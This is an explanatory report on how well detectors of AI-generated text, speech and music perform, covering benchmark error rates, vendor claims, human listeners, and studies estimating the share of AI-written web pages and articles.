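Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 authors. Three then-recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also wrote passages. For some, the model got a basic prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For others, it read five passages by a real author and wrote a new piece in the same style.

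| | Human passages flagged | Basic prompt, missed | Style imitation, missed | Imitated scientific writing, missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

The detectors caught almost all the text that the new models wrote from plain prompts. When the prompts included five sample passages to imitate, the detectors missed at least a tenth of the output, and about a quarter of the scientific writing. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10 to 6 percent. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10 percent of human-written fiction passages and 1 percent of human-written blog posts, and fiction accounted for 16 of its 19 false positives.

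*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found a similar order among seven detectors. Pangram scored 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897, and Binoculars scored lower than all three. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

Detectors differ more in accuracy when software has rewritten the AI text to sound human. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one such tool, StealthGPT, and GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories. Originality.ai missed around 5 percent of the longer passages and up to 21 percent of the shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

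Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested Originality.ai on Arabic articles. The detector was 96 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 8 percent of human texts, but it flagged 88 percent of human articles that Mistral or Gemma-3 models had slightly polished. Those flags are false positives if a study is counting AI-generated text, but not if it is counting AI-assisted text.

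Short texts, which include most social media posts and customer reviews, give detectors less evidence. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters partly for this reason. When Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words, Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. On restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPTZero missed 20 percent and Pangram missed 7 percent.

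### Non-native writers

Early detectors often mislabeled essays by people who write English as a second language as AI-generated. A study that Liang reprints in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest, as expected of writing with a limited vocabulary. The same detectors were almost perfectly accurate on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

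That comparison does not isolate the effect of language, because the two groups also differed in other ways. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that topic, subject conventions and personal habits can also raise scores. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

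Current commercial detectors look much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* tested detectors on applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8 percent of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3 percent, though each applicant submitted at least five. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than many people who run websites in their second language, so false positives may be more common on the open web.

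### Vendors' own error rates

Companies that sell text detectors advertise very low error rates. Pangram claimed 99.98 percent accuracy on AI text for an earlier version of its detector, and GPTZero claims a false-positive rate of 0.08 percent, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent and a miss rate of 0.34 percent.

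The 2 flags on 20,100 old web pages give a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, which is compatible with the company's figure. The company's miss rate agrees much less well with other results, since the same product missed about 13 percent of the English AI text in RAID and 29 percent of the AI text in other languages. If Pangram 4 flags 20 percent of a collection with no false positives, the estimated prevalence is 20.1 percent using the company's miss rate, 23 percent using the RAID rate and 28 percent using the rate for other languages.

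Small independent tests can't confirm false positive rates this low. Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 passages, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent, more than a hundred times the company's figure. Some tests are also less independent than they seem, as four of the eight people who wrote the newspaper study also signed the Pangram 4 report.

A vendor's rate also applies only to the kinds of text the vendor intended the detector for. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations and reference lists out of scope and warns about errors in text extracted from PDF files. A sample of web pages may contain plenty of all three.

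The way researchers prepare text can affect a detector's results. For the admissions study, Isley, Gaebler and Goel removed headers, essay prompts and formatting marks before running the detectors. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7 percent), 865 of them from AI to not AI. The applicants' own words were unchanged, so a false-positive rate measured on the clean text would have been wrong for the raw files.

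## Controlled tests of audio detectors

The best detectors of synthetic speech now make very few mistakes on short, clean recordings of a single voice. Few podcasts sound like that, and most detectors have done much worse on audio collected from social media.

### How a speech detector works

Most current detectors combine two models. The first is a large speech model trained on many hours of audio, for example by filling in hidden stretches. Researchers call this training *self-supervised* because nobody has to label the recordings. The speech model turns each fraction of a second of sound into a list of numbers, called features. The second model is a much smaller classifier, trained on recordings labelled human or synthetic, that turns the features into a single score.

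*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve open detectors, nine of which had this design. Most of the twelve accept exactly four seconds of audio, so the researchers trimmed longer recordings. To check an hour-long episode, a user has to cut it into clips and decide how to combine the scores.

### Equal error rates

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it catch more synthetic speech but also wrongly flag more human speech. The *equal error rate*, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false-positive rate are equal. Researchers can rank detectors by this single number. Guessing gives an EER of 50 percent.

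A detector whose EER sounds acceptable can still give a very misleading count. Suppose a detector has an EER of 10 percent and 50 of the 1,000 clips in a collection (5 percent) are synthetic. It flags 45 of the synthetic clips and 95 of the 950 human ones. The 140 flagged clips make up 14 percent of the collection, and only about a third of them are synthetic. The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true 5 percent, but only if both error rates are 10 percent on this collection.

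### From the laboratory to circulating audio

The standard laboratory tests come from ASVspoof, a series of public contests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that the main evaluation set of the latest edition has 680,774 recordings, about four fifths of them synthetic. According to *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organisers compressed some recordings with MP3 and other methods, and added synthetic speech optimised to fool detectors.

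The best single system in the 2024 contest had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.56 percent, according to *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025). By late 2026, four commercial detectors had EERs between 0.38 and 0.79 percent on the same data, and Neural Defend reported 0.14 percent for its own detector, ARCAS.

Low error rates on one test set have been a poor guide to error rates on another. Dowerah and colleagues ran their twelve open detectors and three commercial ones on 14 public test sets. All but one of the open detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. The table gives EERs for four of the fifteen detectors. In-the-Wild contains fake and real recordings of public figures from social media and video sites, and SONAR contains speech from more recent generators.

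| EER, percent | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | SONAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.39 | 9.92 | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| XLSR+SLS | 0.23 | 18.76 | 7.45 | 24.72 |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 0.22 | 16.24 | 11.19 | 46.12 |
| AASIST | 0.82 | 35.53 | 43.00 | 57.47 |

On ASVspoof 2019 the three open detectors look about as good as the commercial one. On SONAR, two of them are close to guessing.

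*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Many of the recordings came from a checking service that journalists used. Three open detectors had AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on ASVspoof 2019. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so guessing gives 0.5.) On the circulating audio, their AUCs were 0.43 to 0.58 and their EERs were 43 to 55 percent. Retraining them on 60 percent of this audio lowered their EERs on the rest to between 15 and 21 percent. The best commercial detector was 89 percent accurate and caught 84 percent of the fakes.

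Two features of this test bias its results in opposite directions. People tend to submit recordings they can't judge for themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of podcasts. But when the labellers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this rule favours commercial detectors.

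Detectors have improved since then. Dowerah and colleagues also report a *pooled* EER, which applies one threshold to all 14 test sets together and so better reflects the task of scanning a mixed catalogue. The best pooled EER in their 2025 paper was 3.00 percent. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 1.45 percent by July 2026. But all 14 sets are public, so developers can tune their detectors to similar material. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that several popular benchmarks, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contain no speech from newer generators such as Dia2 and Maya1.

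### Error rates at the default threshold

Podonos, which runs an independent leaderboard, scores each detector at its default setting, because a company that buys a detector has to use some threshold and finding the equal-error threshold requires labeled clips. Its test set has 4,524 English clips in six file formats, averaging 4.8 seconds. Half are human and half come from about 25 generators. Podonos keeps the labels private.

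Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce the October 2026 results for 28 detectors. The last column below applies six detectors' error rates to a hypothetical catalogue in which 5 percent of clips are synthetic.

| Detector | Human clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed | Flagged share at 5% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
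| ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Hiya | 0.5% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 10.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 5.8% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 55.8% |
| AntiDeepfake (open) | 0.4% | 58.6% | 2.5% |

The same catalogue would appear to be 2.5 percent or 56 percent synthetic, depending on the detector. Hive's estimate is close to the true share only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out at this prevalence. The AntiDeepfake result is also a reason to be cautious about benchmarks, since another model from that family had an EER of just 1.20 percent on In-the-Wild in *DetectZoo* (2026).

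The top-scoring detectors would probably make more errors on podcasts than their scores suggest. All the human clips come from three public collections of clean, mostly read speech, which any developer can train on. Companies now run their own detectors and send Podonos the verdicts, and each company sees its score before deciding whether to publish it. Neural Defend, whose employees wrote the report, makes the top-ranked detector. Reality Defender declined 17 percent of the files, including every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds, and Podonos scored it only on the rest.

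### What makes podcasts difficult

Podcast makers compress their episodes, usually as MP3 files, and some apps and hosting companies compress them again. This compression can make detectors mistake human speech for synthetic speech. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, the detector was almost perfect on every type of synthetic speech in ASVspoof 5, and its errors came from human recordings that the organisers had compressed, some of them severely. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports an equal error rate of 1.17 percent on clean audio and much worse results on audio compressed first as MP3 and then with a neural codec, which uses a neural network to compress audio.

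Compression may affect newer detectors less than the choice of generator does. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that one detector's equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 ranged from 2.88 to 4.48 percent across types of compression and from 0.48 to 7.74 percent across types of synthetic speech.

Many podcasts have music under the talk. In tests by Chandra and colleagues, background music cut the accuracy of the retrained detectors by 18 points and raised their miss rate by 26 points. A count that doesn't correct for this would miss many synthetic shows that use background music. Simulated room echo also raised the equal error rates of three leading open detectors by about half when Dowerah and colleagues added it to ASVspoof 5.

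Conversation adds further problems for detectors because speakers interrupt each other and a clip may contain two voices. *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake* (2026) found no earlier research on detecting fakes in such recordings and introduced a set of 2,830 two-speaker clips. This lack of research affects one of the easiest ways to make an AI podcast, Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into two-person conversations.

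A podcast with a human host may include an advertisement read by a cloned voice. A detector that processes only the start of the file will miss an ad in the twentieth minute. The free *AI Speech Classifier* from ElevenLabs, a large voice-generation company, uses only the first minute of an upload.

That tool is also much narrower than its name suggests, because it estimates only whether a clip came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier* reports a precision of 99 percent (the share of flags that are right) and a sensitivity of 80 percent. If half the test files came from ElevenLabs, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8 percent. Precision would then drop to about 84 percent in a catalogue where ElevenLabs made 5 percent of the clips. According to ElevenLabs' help pages, the classifier works only for the company's older models, and a newer tool looks for a watermark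 instead. A researcher who scanned podcasts with either tool would measure only ElevenLabs' share of synthetic speech and would count every other generator's voices as human.

### From clips to episodes

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human clips, and a researcher tests 60 clips from each hour-long episode, one per minute. The chance that a human episode has no false flags is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent, so about 45 percent of human episodes would have at least one. If the researcher instead split the whole hour into 900 four-second clips, almost every human episode would have a false flag.

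The rule for combining clips therefore matters as much as the detector. The table compares three rules for 60 clips, assuming the detector catches 70 percent of synthetic clips and errors are independent. The middle column is for a human-hosted episode with a synthetic insert covering three clips.

| Call an episode AI if the detector flags | Human episode | Human episode, three synthetic clips | Fully synthetic episode |
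| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least 1 clip | 45% | 98% | over 99% |
| at least 3 clips | 2% | 56% | over 99% |
| more than half the clips | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99% |

The majority rule works very well for counting fully synthetic episodes, even with a mediocre detector, but it cannot find inserts. The one-clip rule finds nearly all inserts but also flags almost half the human episodes. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they are counting fully synthetic episodes or inserts before they choose a rule.

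Real errors are not independent, because all the clips in an episode share a host, a microphone and a compression setting. In the extreme case, a detector would flag every clip in 1 percent of human episodes and none in the rest. All three rules would then wrongly flag 1 percent of human episodes, which is lower than the 45 percent for the one-clip rule but much higher than the table's figure for the majority rule. The safest approach is to run the whole procedure on episodes from before 2022 and measure the false-positive rate per episode directly.

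### Music

Music detectors look for traces that a generator's decoder, the part that produces the final sound, leaves in the audio. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (Frohmann, Epure and colleagues, 2025), a study from the streaming service Deezer, reports that small detectors of this kind can exceed 99 percent accuracy on generators they trained on but perform poorly on others. *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect* describes an extreme example, a classifier that learned to recognise music that had passed through Encodec, a neural codec. It scored 99.8 percent on new examples but found almost no trace of AI in songs by the generators Suno and Udio, or even in music by MusicGen, which uses Encodec.

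Speech over music makes AI-generated music harder to detect. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (2026) tested detectors on 3,294 one-minute excerpts that imitate television audio. Detectors that did well on streaming music had F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, below 60 percent when the music was short or in the background. In a follow-up, *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026), two detectors trained on low-quality audio scored above 99 percent on clean music but did significantly worse when speech covered it. A detector that works on a streaming service's catalogue may therefore fail on a podcast's theme tune.

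### Transcribing the episode

Researchers can also transcribe an episode with speech-recognition software and run a text detector on the transcript. This avoids most of the problems with sound, because compression and an unfamiliar voice hardly change the words. However, it tests whether AI wrote the words rather than whether the voice is synthetic.

| | Human voice | Synthetic voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
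| Human script | neither method flags it | audio detector only |
| AI script | text detector only | both methods |

Audio detectors seem to judge only the voice. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), Resemble AI tested its own detector on 10,240 clips and found that its accuracy on harmless and malicious scripts differed by no more than two percentage points. A study that used both audio and text detectors couldn't just add their counts, because it would count episodes flagged by both twice.

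The closest thing to a test of the transcript method used songs. Frohmann and colleagues used Suno to turn about 3,600 AI-written lyrics in nine languages into songs, then trained a small classifier to distinguish transcripts of these songs from transcripts of about 3,700 real ones. Its average recall (the share of a class that a detector recognises) was 90.7 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for a classifier given clean lyrics and 97.4 percent for one that analysed the sound. Accuracy varied by language, and recall for Japanese was only 77 percent.

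The classifier that analysed the sound was better on familiar audio, but the transcript method was more robust when the researchers altered the recordings or switched to a generator that neither had trained on. The detector in *Double Entendre* (2025) combined transcribed lyrics with features of the sung voice and outperformed detectors that used lyrics alone.

Frohmann and colleagues argue that few people would pay for a professional recording of AI-written lyrics, so AI lyrics usually indicate a fully AI song. That reasoning doesn't apply to podcasts, because reading a chatbot's script into a microphone costs almost nothing. Text detectors' error rates may not apply either, because researchers have tested the detectors on web pages and essays, while spontaneous talk contains filler words and simpler vocabulary. In *PodEval*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that real podcasts had less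 varied vocabulary than GPT-4's scripts but conveyed more information. A study that used transcripts would need its own negative control, such as transcripts of old episodes.

### How well people can tell

Some podcast audits rely on a person listening and deciding whether the voice is synthetic. In most experiments, listeners are right on 60 to 80 percent of clips, according to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026).

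Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran the largest such experiment, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on speech from 138 generators. Players recognised 71.2 percent of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1 percent of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7 percent. People had apparently become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting fakes. Players caught 61.3 percent of clips from commercial generators, the kind a podcast producer is likely to use. A machine detector classified 94.5 percent of all clips correctly, but only 83.7 percent of clips from one family of newer generators.

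These rates are very poor for counting synthetic clips. If 5 of every 100 clips were synthetic, a listener who catches 61.3 percent of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 35.9 percent of human ones would flag about 37 of the 100, and about 3 of those flags would be right. The correction formula would then magnify any error in the flagged share about fourfold.

The players volunteered, and the game showed them hard fakes more often than easy ones, so its figures don't show how well typical listeners detect typical fakes. It also told them the answer after each clip. Players got 67 percent right in their first five rounds and 71 percent after more than fifteen, and further practice didn't help. People who rated themselves as experts in computing did about 4 percentage points better than everyone else.

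Professional training doesn't guarantee better results. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners judged Czech recordings in which some sentences were synthetic. One missed three of the four sentences made with ElevenLabs. The other caught all four but also labeled 7 of the 12 genuine sentences around them as synthetic.

Cloned voices are especially convincing as imitations of a particular person. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), which tested clones of more than 200 speakers, listeners took the clone and the original for the same person about 80 percent of the time but identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. Listeners did worse with partly synthetic speech in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), catching 29 percent of the synthetic segments in mixed clips. They identified none of the five fully synthetic clips by majority vote, perhaps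 because those clips contained no human speech for comparison, though five clips are too few to support much of a conclusion.

If researchers test a detector against listeners' verdicts, they will count the listeners' mistakes as the detector's. On a balanced set of clips like those in Müller and Choong's game, a perfect detector would disagree with a typical player about a third of the time. Having people confirm a detector's flags may also help less than expected. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites the earlier version of the game as evidence that people and machines tend to fail on the same kinds of fake, but Müller and Choong cite another study in which the errors of people and machines complemented each other.

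Podcast auditors have an advantage over the people in these experiments because they can listen for longer. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that listening tests almost always use short, isolated sentences, which makes it hard to notice a voice or accent that drifts. Xiao and colleagues came closer to real listening by playing people the first, middle and final minute of podcasts. Listeners rated real podcasts well above AI ones for how human they seemed. In a separate test with 15-to-25-second clips of dialogue, real podcasts again came first and NotebookLM second. However, the researchers had discarded judges who failed to put the real podcast in their top two at least half the time, which removed some of the people most likely to prefer the AI versions. Both tests also measured average ratings, which can differ clearly between real and AI podcasts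 even when listeners often misjudge individual shows.

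## Random samples of web pages

Search engines build their indexes from the open web, so the amount of AI text there indicates how much they could return in results. Several teams have estimated this amount by running detectors on pages from a large archive. Some estimated the share of AI text among all pages in a crawl, others looked only at newly published pages, and one team classified whole sites.

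### A sample of five million pages

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They wanted to compare well-linked sites with obscure ones, but a simple random sample would have included few pages from the best-linked sites. They therefore ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, divided the ranking into six tiers and drew 20,000 domains, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier. They then picked pages at random within each domain, which gave about 72,000 eligible pages per snapshot.

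Well-linked sites are heavily overrepresented in this sample, so the share of its pages flagged as AI-generated isn't a direct estimate of the share across the web. The researchers used a single statistical model to correct for this and for the detectors' errors.

The model divides pages into groups by language, length, tier and domain ending (.com, .gov and so on). The data contain 394 such groups. In each snapshot a group has an unknown AI share, θ, which depends on the group's characteristics and the date:

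log[θ / (1 − θ)] = baseline + tier + domain ending + length + language + change over time

The logarithm on the left keeps θ between 0 and 1. Each characteristic has the same effect in every group, so a group with only a few sampled pages gets an estimate close to those of similar groups.

The second part of the model connects θ to the flags. If two detectors make independent errors, the probability that both flag a page is

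θ × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

Similar expressions give the probabilities that only one detector flags the page or that neither does. Suppose the first detector catches 70 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones, while the second catches 40 percent and wrongly flags 3 percent. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 pages.

| Outcome | If 20% of pages are AI | If 30% of pages are AI |
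| --- | --- | --- |
| Both detectors flag the page | 57 | 85 |
| Only the first flags it | 123 | 160 |
| Only the second flags it | 47 | 56 |
| Neither flags it | 773 | 699 |

If the real counts were 85, 160, 56 and 699, a share of 30 percent would fit them far better than 20 percent.

The error rates are unknown too, so the model estimates them together with θ from the pre-2022 snapshots and the labelled benchmarks, and lets them shift once after 2021. Open Pangram scored every page, but Binoculars scored only pages with some English.

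The researchers then used a sampling algorithm to generate 8,000 sets of values for these unknowns, each consistent with the flags, the benchmarks and the priors. For each set, they averaged the groups' AI shares, weighting each group by its number of eligible pages in the full snapshot. For August 2026, the mean of the 8,000 results is 23.6 percent, and the middle 95 percent of them range from 22.9 to 24.4 percent. Visokay and colleagues report this mean as "about 24 percent" of pages having AI-generated or AI-edited text.

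### Where the AI text is

The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, then by 8.1 points a year until August 2026. Estimates for August 2026 differ widely between types of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated AI share |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Most-linked tier | 11.6% |
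| Least-linked tier | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

These characteristics overlap. For example, a government page is less likely to be on an obscure site. To separate their effects, Visokay and colleagues recalculated each estimate as if the groups had the same mix of other characteristics. The differences mostly remained. The share for English-only pages was still about twice that for pages without English, and the share for the least-linked tier was still more than twice that for the most-linked. The gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 24 points to 19. The adjusted .gov and .edu figures are partly extrapolations, because most combinations of characteristics in the common mix don't occur on those sites.

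The difference between long and short pages is less certain. The model assumes that a detector catches the same proportion of AI text at every length, although detectors generally do worse on short texts. If they miss more AI text on short pages, the true difference is smaller.

Between December 2021 and August 2026 the overall share rose by 21.7 points, and 17.1 of those came from the two tiers of least-linked sites. Of the 17.1 points, 15.7 came from AI text becoming more common on these sites' pages, and the rest from those pages taking up more of the crawl. These tiers include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

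The researchers also defined an exposure-weighted estimate, which counts a page for more if its domain has a high PageRank, but they published no result for it. Their other figures allow a rough bound. The AI share rises from tier to tier as links become scarcer, and the researchers report that share for the top two tiers and the last. Weighting each tier by its average share of PageRank gives an exposure-weighted AI share of about 16 to 21 percent, depending on the unreported values for the three tiers in between.

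### How firm the 24 percent is

The published interval is only 1.5 points wide, but it is calculated as if the model's assumptions were correct. Visokay and colleagues refitted the model in 16 other ways. The estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent in every version that allowed the AI share to change over time and the error rates to change after 2021. It rose to 27.7 percent when they kept the error rates fixed, though that version fitted the data much worse.

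The researchers also tried letting the false-positive rate drift gradually instead of shifting once. In a small pilot, the estimated AI share for August 2026 ranged from 9 to 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed, and the estimates declined late in the series. The data could not distinguish this version from the single-shift version, because more false positives raise the flagged share just as more AI text does. They therefore say their estimate of the final level depends on the false-positive rate having changed only once. A large late rise in false positives seems unlikely, but these data cannot rule it out.

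The model also assumes that Open Pangram has high sensitivity, which pushes the estimate the other way. For some kinds of English page, the sensitivity and specificity it assigns to the detector add up to 1.97 before the shift. Specificity can't exceed 1, so sensitivity must be at least 0.97, and it is still about 0.93 or higher after the shift. On RAID, the detector caught only 72 percent of AI texts. If it did no better on the web, the same share of flagged pages would imply that about 43 percent of English-only pages contained AI text, instead of 33 percent. The high sensitivity may be right, since the detector did very well on co-written text and many web pages are probably co-written, but the estimate for English depends heavily on it.

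The model also puts the share of AI text at about 2 percent in December 2021, and at up to 4.9 percent in one tier in 2019, although there was hardly any AI text in those years and Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the pages it scored from that period. Part of these early estimates must therefore be false positives, and so may a percentage point or two of the recent one.

The figure for pages without English is the least reliable. It ranges from 13.3 to 18.4 percent when the error rates are varied. Only one detector scored these pages, and the multilingual benchmark gives a rough estimate of its sensitivity.

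Pages from the same site tend to resemble each other, and the model accounts for this only through the site's tier and domain ending, so the interval is probably too narrow even if every other assumption holds. The estimate also leaves out most social media posts, which are either too short to count or inaccessible to Common Crawl.

### The Pew Research Center's sample

Bestvater and colleagues used a simpler design, drawing 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. They ran Open Pangram on the body text and chose a threshold of 0.2 to match the results of Pangram 3.3, a paid product that sorts text into categories instead of only giving a score.

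To compare the products, they ran both on 62,370 pages from seven snapshots. The two agreed on 96 percent of pages, and their *kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90 percent of pages, because both products classify most pages as human-written. If the products flagged about equally many pages, each missed roughly a third of those that the other flagged. The total shares they flagged were much closer than their page-by-page results, and a study of prevalence needs only the totals.

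The 10 percent figure from the July 2026 sample has a sampling margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages flagged, without correcting for false positives or misses.

Bestvater and colleagues also compared domain endings, averaging the samples from the first half of 2026. The detector flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages, 1.0 percent of .edu pages and 0.8 percent of .gov pages. The .gov figure represents only about five of 669 pages, which is enough to show that AI text is rare on .gov sites but not to track a trend.

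The 35 percent estimate for pages dated after ChatGPT's release has a margin of error of at least 2.4 points, because at most about 1,500 of the July pages had a date and some of those were older than ChatGPT.

The researchers also found evidence of AI writing without a detector, by checking pages published since ChatGPT's release for features that models overuse. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and a list of words that models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. The favoured words had almost doubled by late 2023 and have changed little since, while em dashes only began to climb in 2025. People may also pick up these habits from reading AI text, so the counts support the upward trend but can't be used to estimate the share of text written by AI.

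### Newly published pages

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took 33 monthly samples of web addresses between August 2022 and May 2025 from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine stores copies of web pages. To keep popular sites from dominating, they balanced the samples by date of first capture, file type, domain ending and the page's depth within its site. Visokay and colleagues describe the result as one address per host, so a large news site counts no more than a personal blog.

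For each address, Dolezal and colleagues retrieved the oldest copy in the archive, extracted the main text and kept only the longest paragraph. They dropped non-English pages and pages whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words. They ran Pangram v3, which had done best in their own comparison of detectors, on the remaining paragraphs and counted a page if its paragraph was classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

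The share of new sites flagged by the detector rose from zero before ChatGPT's release to about 35 percent by mid-2025. In the detailed results, the figure is "as much as" 35 percent of the sites added in a given month, and the published curve is smoothed, so 35 percent is closer to a peak than to an average for the period. The paper gives no margin of error and does not correct for the detector's errors.

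The study reached its 35 percent figure by classifying each page from its longest paragraph, so a human article with one long AI-written passage counts as AI, and an AI article whose longest paragraph is a quotation may count as human. The study also treats the date the archive first captured a page as its publication date, so a page written in 2012 but first archived in 2024 counts as new in 2024. Humans wrote nearly all such pages, so including them lowers the measured share of AI content.

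*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the search-marketing company Graphite, covers a narrower class of page. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 URLs from the Common Crawl pages that were in English, had at least 100 words and carried a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. The pages also had to have *schema markup*, a hidden label that identifies a page as an article to search engines, and be classified by Graphite's own software as articles or list-style articles.

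Three commercial detectors (Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero) scored every article. Graphite wanted to count articles that were mostly AI-generated, but the detectors' outputs differ, so it needed a rule for each:

- For Pangram, an article counted if the AI and AI-assisted parts together outweighed the human part.
- For Copyleaks, which has no AI-assisted category, it counted if the AI part outweighed the human part.
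- For GPTZero, it counted if the verdict was "AI" or "mixed".

The rules for Pangram and GPTZero included some articles that a person wrote and a model revised, but there were few of these. GPTZero classified 6.4 percent of all articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9 percent.

Graphite calculated the AI share for each quarter with each of three detectors and averaged the results. The share reached 35.9 percent a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025. It was 50.9 percent at the end of 2025 and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite's earlier study, from October 2025, used one detector and gave shares 3.3 percentage points higher on average. The researchers suggest that growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles do poorly in search, but they didn't test that explanation in this study.

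In the company's tests, its three detectors flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent of 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT as AI-generated. They missed 0.1 to 2.0 percent of 6,000 articles that three recent models wrote from short summaries of real ones. Correcting for the average of these error rates barely changes the 49.9 percent estimate. But articles written from summaries with a single prompt are an easy test. If the detectors missed 10 percent of AI articles on the web, about the rate Epoch AI found when models imitated an author's style, the true share would be about 55 percent.

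The test on old articles also has a weakness. Graphite judged an article's age by the date on the page, but the copies came from a 2026 crawl. If a site used a chatbot to rewrite a 2021 article but kept the original date, correctly flagging it as AI-generated would count as a false positive.

The conditions for inclusion matter more. Schema markup helps a page appear in search results, so sites that use it are more likely to be competing for search traffic and to have a reason to produce articles cheaply. Graphite's figure is best read as the AI share of dated, search-oriented English articles, and is little evidence about shop pages, forums or government notices.

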